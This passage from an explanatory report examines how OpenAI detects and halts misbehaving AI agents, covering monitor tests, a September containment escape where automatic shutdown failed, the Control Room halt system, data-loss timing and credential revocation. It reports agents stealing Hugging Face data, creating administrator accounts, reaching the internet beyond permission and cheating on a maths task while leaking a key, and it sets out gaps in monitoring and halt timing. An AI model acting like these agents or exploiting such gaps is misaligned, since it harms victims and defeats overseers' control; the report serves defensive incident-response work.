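All three are retrospective tests that OpenAI ran on a case it already understood. OpenAI expanded its monitoring because of this incident, so the monitor should be able to detect it. OpenAI also describes the action-review result and the hundredfold reduction as preliminary. In a similar exercise the same month, OpenAI replayed cases in which another model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. OpenAI judged the misses to be of low severity. Replays like these can count misses only among cases that people have already found. When AISI built a monitor to find models cheating in its tests, it checked the monitor against examples that staff had identified by hand, and still treated the results as a lower bound.

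The hundredfold reduction also does not necessarily make another incident a hundred times less likely. If the same reduction had applied to the July attack, about seven agents would have joined instead of 700. Seven could still have been enough, because a single agent found the first way in.

Even a perfect monitor would only have paged people, who would still have had to act. Outside checks are at an early stage. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would begin evaluating its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

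### The September alert and the autumn pause

An incident on 20 September was a fairer test of the new monitor, because OpenAI had not seen the case before. An agent in training gained limited internet access during a search task and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed and that the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

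The Beijing News also reports that OpenAI's team was confused about whether to pause the run. The monitor had failed to flag some earlier attempts to reach outside services, and a separate system for watching network traffic did not cover that training environment. Detection still worked reasonably well in September, but the response was much worse. If this alert was of the most serious kind, the 30-minute rule should have stopped the run within about 45 minutes of the behaviour starting.

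OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated, and added two independent layers of network blocking. After the July warning about its package service, it had resumed cyber evaluations within two days. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved and planned to start a new training run instead. Starting again addresses what the model had already learned, which the July repairs did not.

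OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had become more persistent but that the company's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Persistence was one of the traits OpenAI had trained into the model behind most of the July attack.

### How quickly OpenAI can now stop a run

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company introduced in November to track and stop research jobs. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how the system stops a job. The monitor sends the system the identity of the job that should stop. When that job next requests output from the model, the computers running the model check whether it still has permission. If it doesn't, they refuse, and without that output the agent can't choose another action.

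OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, puts the longest delay between an order to halt and the halt itself at 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which occurs because the computers store each permission briefly before checking it again. If Control Room fails, frontier research jobs lose access to the model until Control Room recovers. This makes the halt more reliable than one that depends on a working stop button in each researcher's program.

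Finding every copy of a model took days. OpenAI's teams reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack, but six days later the company found another version still in use.

### Whether the halt comes before the data leaves

The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the delay. What matters to the victim is the whole period from the start of the transfer:

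data lost = transfer rate × (time to notice + time to alert + time to decide + time to halt)

Suppose a company limits outgoing traffic to 100 gigabytes a day, as in the earlier example of model weights. The table uses OpenAI's published times.

| Time from start of transfer to halt | Where the time comes from | Data lost |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | Someone orders a halt as the transfer begins | About 41 MB |
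| About 61 minutes | Instant detection, both 30-minute periods used in full, then the halt | About 4.2 GB |
| About 2 hours 48 minutes | The September response | About 12 GB |

The last row takes only its timing from the September agent, which sent questions to a chatbot rather than stolen files. None of these delays would give an agent enough time to send out a usable copy of a one-terabyte model. But even the shortest would be long enough to send the whole 16-megabyte archive from the earlier example, which would take about 14 seconds.

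Monitoring can therefore stop a small theft only during the preparation, and the length of the preparation varies widely. In July, about 44 hours passed between the agents' first look at Hugging Face's internal data and their download of its source code. An alert to staff a day before that first look would have left plenty of time, even with an hour's delay, but the alert that led OpenAI to the theft came about six and a half days after the download. DTEX's jobs took only 10 and 24 minutes from start to finish, so OpenAI's staff could meet both of their 30-minute targets and still be too late to stop a theft that fast.

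For an office agent with access to sensitive files, action review and human approval matter more than stopping the agent quickly, because they hold the transfer until someone or something has checked it. A reasoning monitor is more useful against a long intrusion or an agent that has to search for valuable data before taking it. A company can also make the agent wait a few minutes before any large or unusual transfer, so that the monitor has time to finish.

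### Revoking credentials and dealing with the copy

Stopping an agent does not cancel the passwords and keys it has collected, and another agent or a person can still use them. In the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own systems, agents regained administrator control with key material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Some of the access passes agents obtained were valid for a year.

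TechSpot describes a simpler case that OpenAI has since disclosed. An internal model published a researcher's GitHub key in a public repository while trying to cheat on a mathematics task. Anyone who saw the key could have used it until someone revoked it, whether or not the model was still running.

A company that stops a suspect agent should suspend the agent's own account and then cancel every credential the agent could have read. A log of the agent's tool calls makes this much easier, because without one the company has to replace every key the agent could reach, which may interrupt services that depend on those keys. Hugging Face revoked the keys it knew were affected and then replaced others as a precaution. Responders also have to end any program the agent has started, since a file transfer may continue after the model stops producing output.

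Stopping the agent after it has transferred the data leaves most of the leverage in place. A criminal or dishonest employee who has the copy no longer needs the agent and can still prove they have the data and threaten to publish it. Stopping the agent helps more if it was going to make the demand itself, because it may then never send one, though someone else could still find the copy.

A company may still be able to delete data that an agent has already sent out. OpenAI arranged the removal of publicly accessible files that its agents had left in an outside storage account. Deletion removes the leverage for extortion only if nobody has already downloaded the files, and the storage provider's records may not show whether anyone has. The company can at least use the agent's log to see which files the agent sent and where, which would help it judge any demand.
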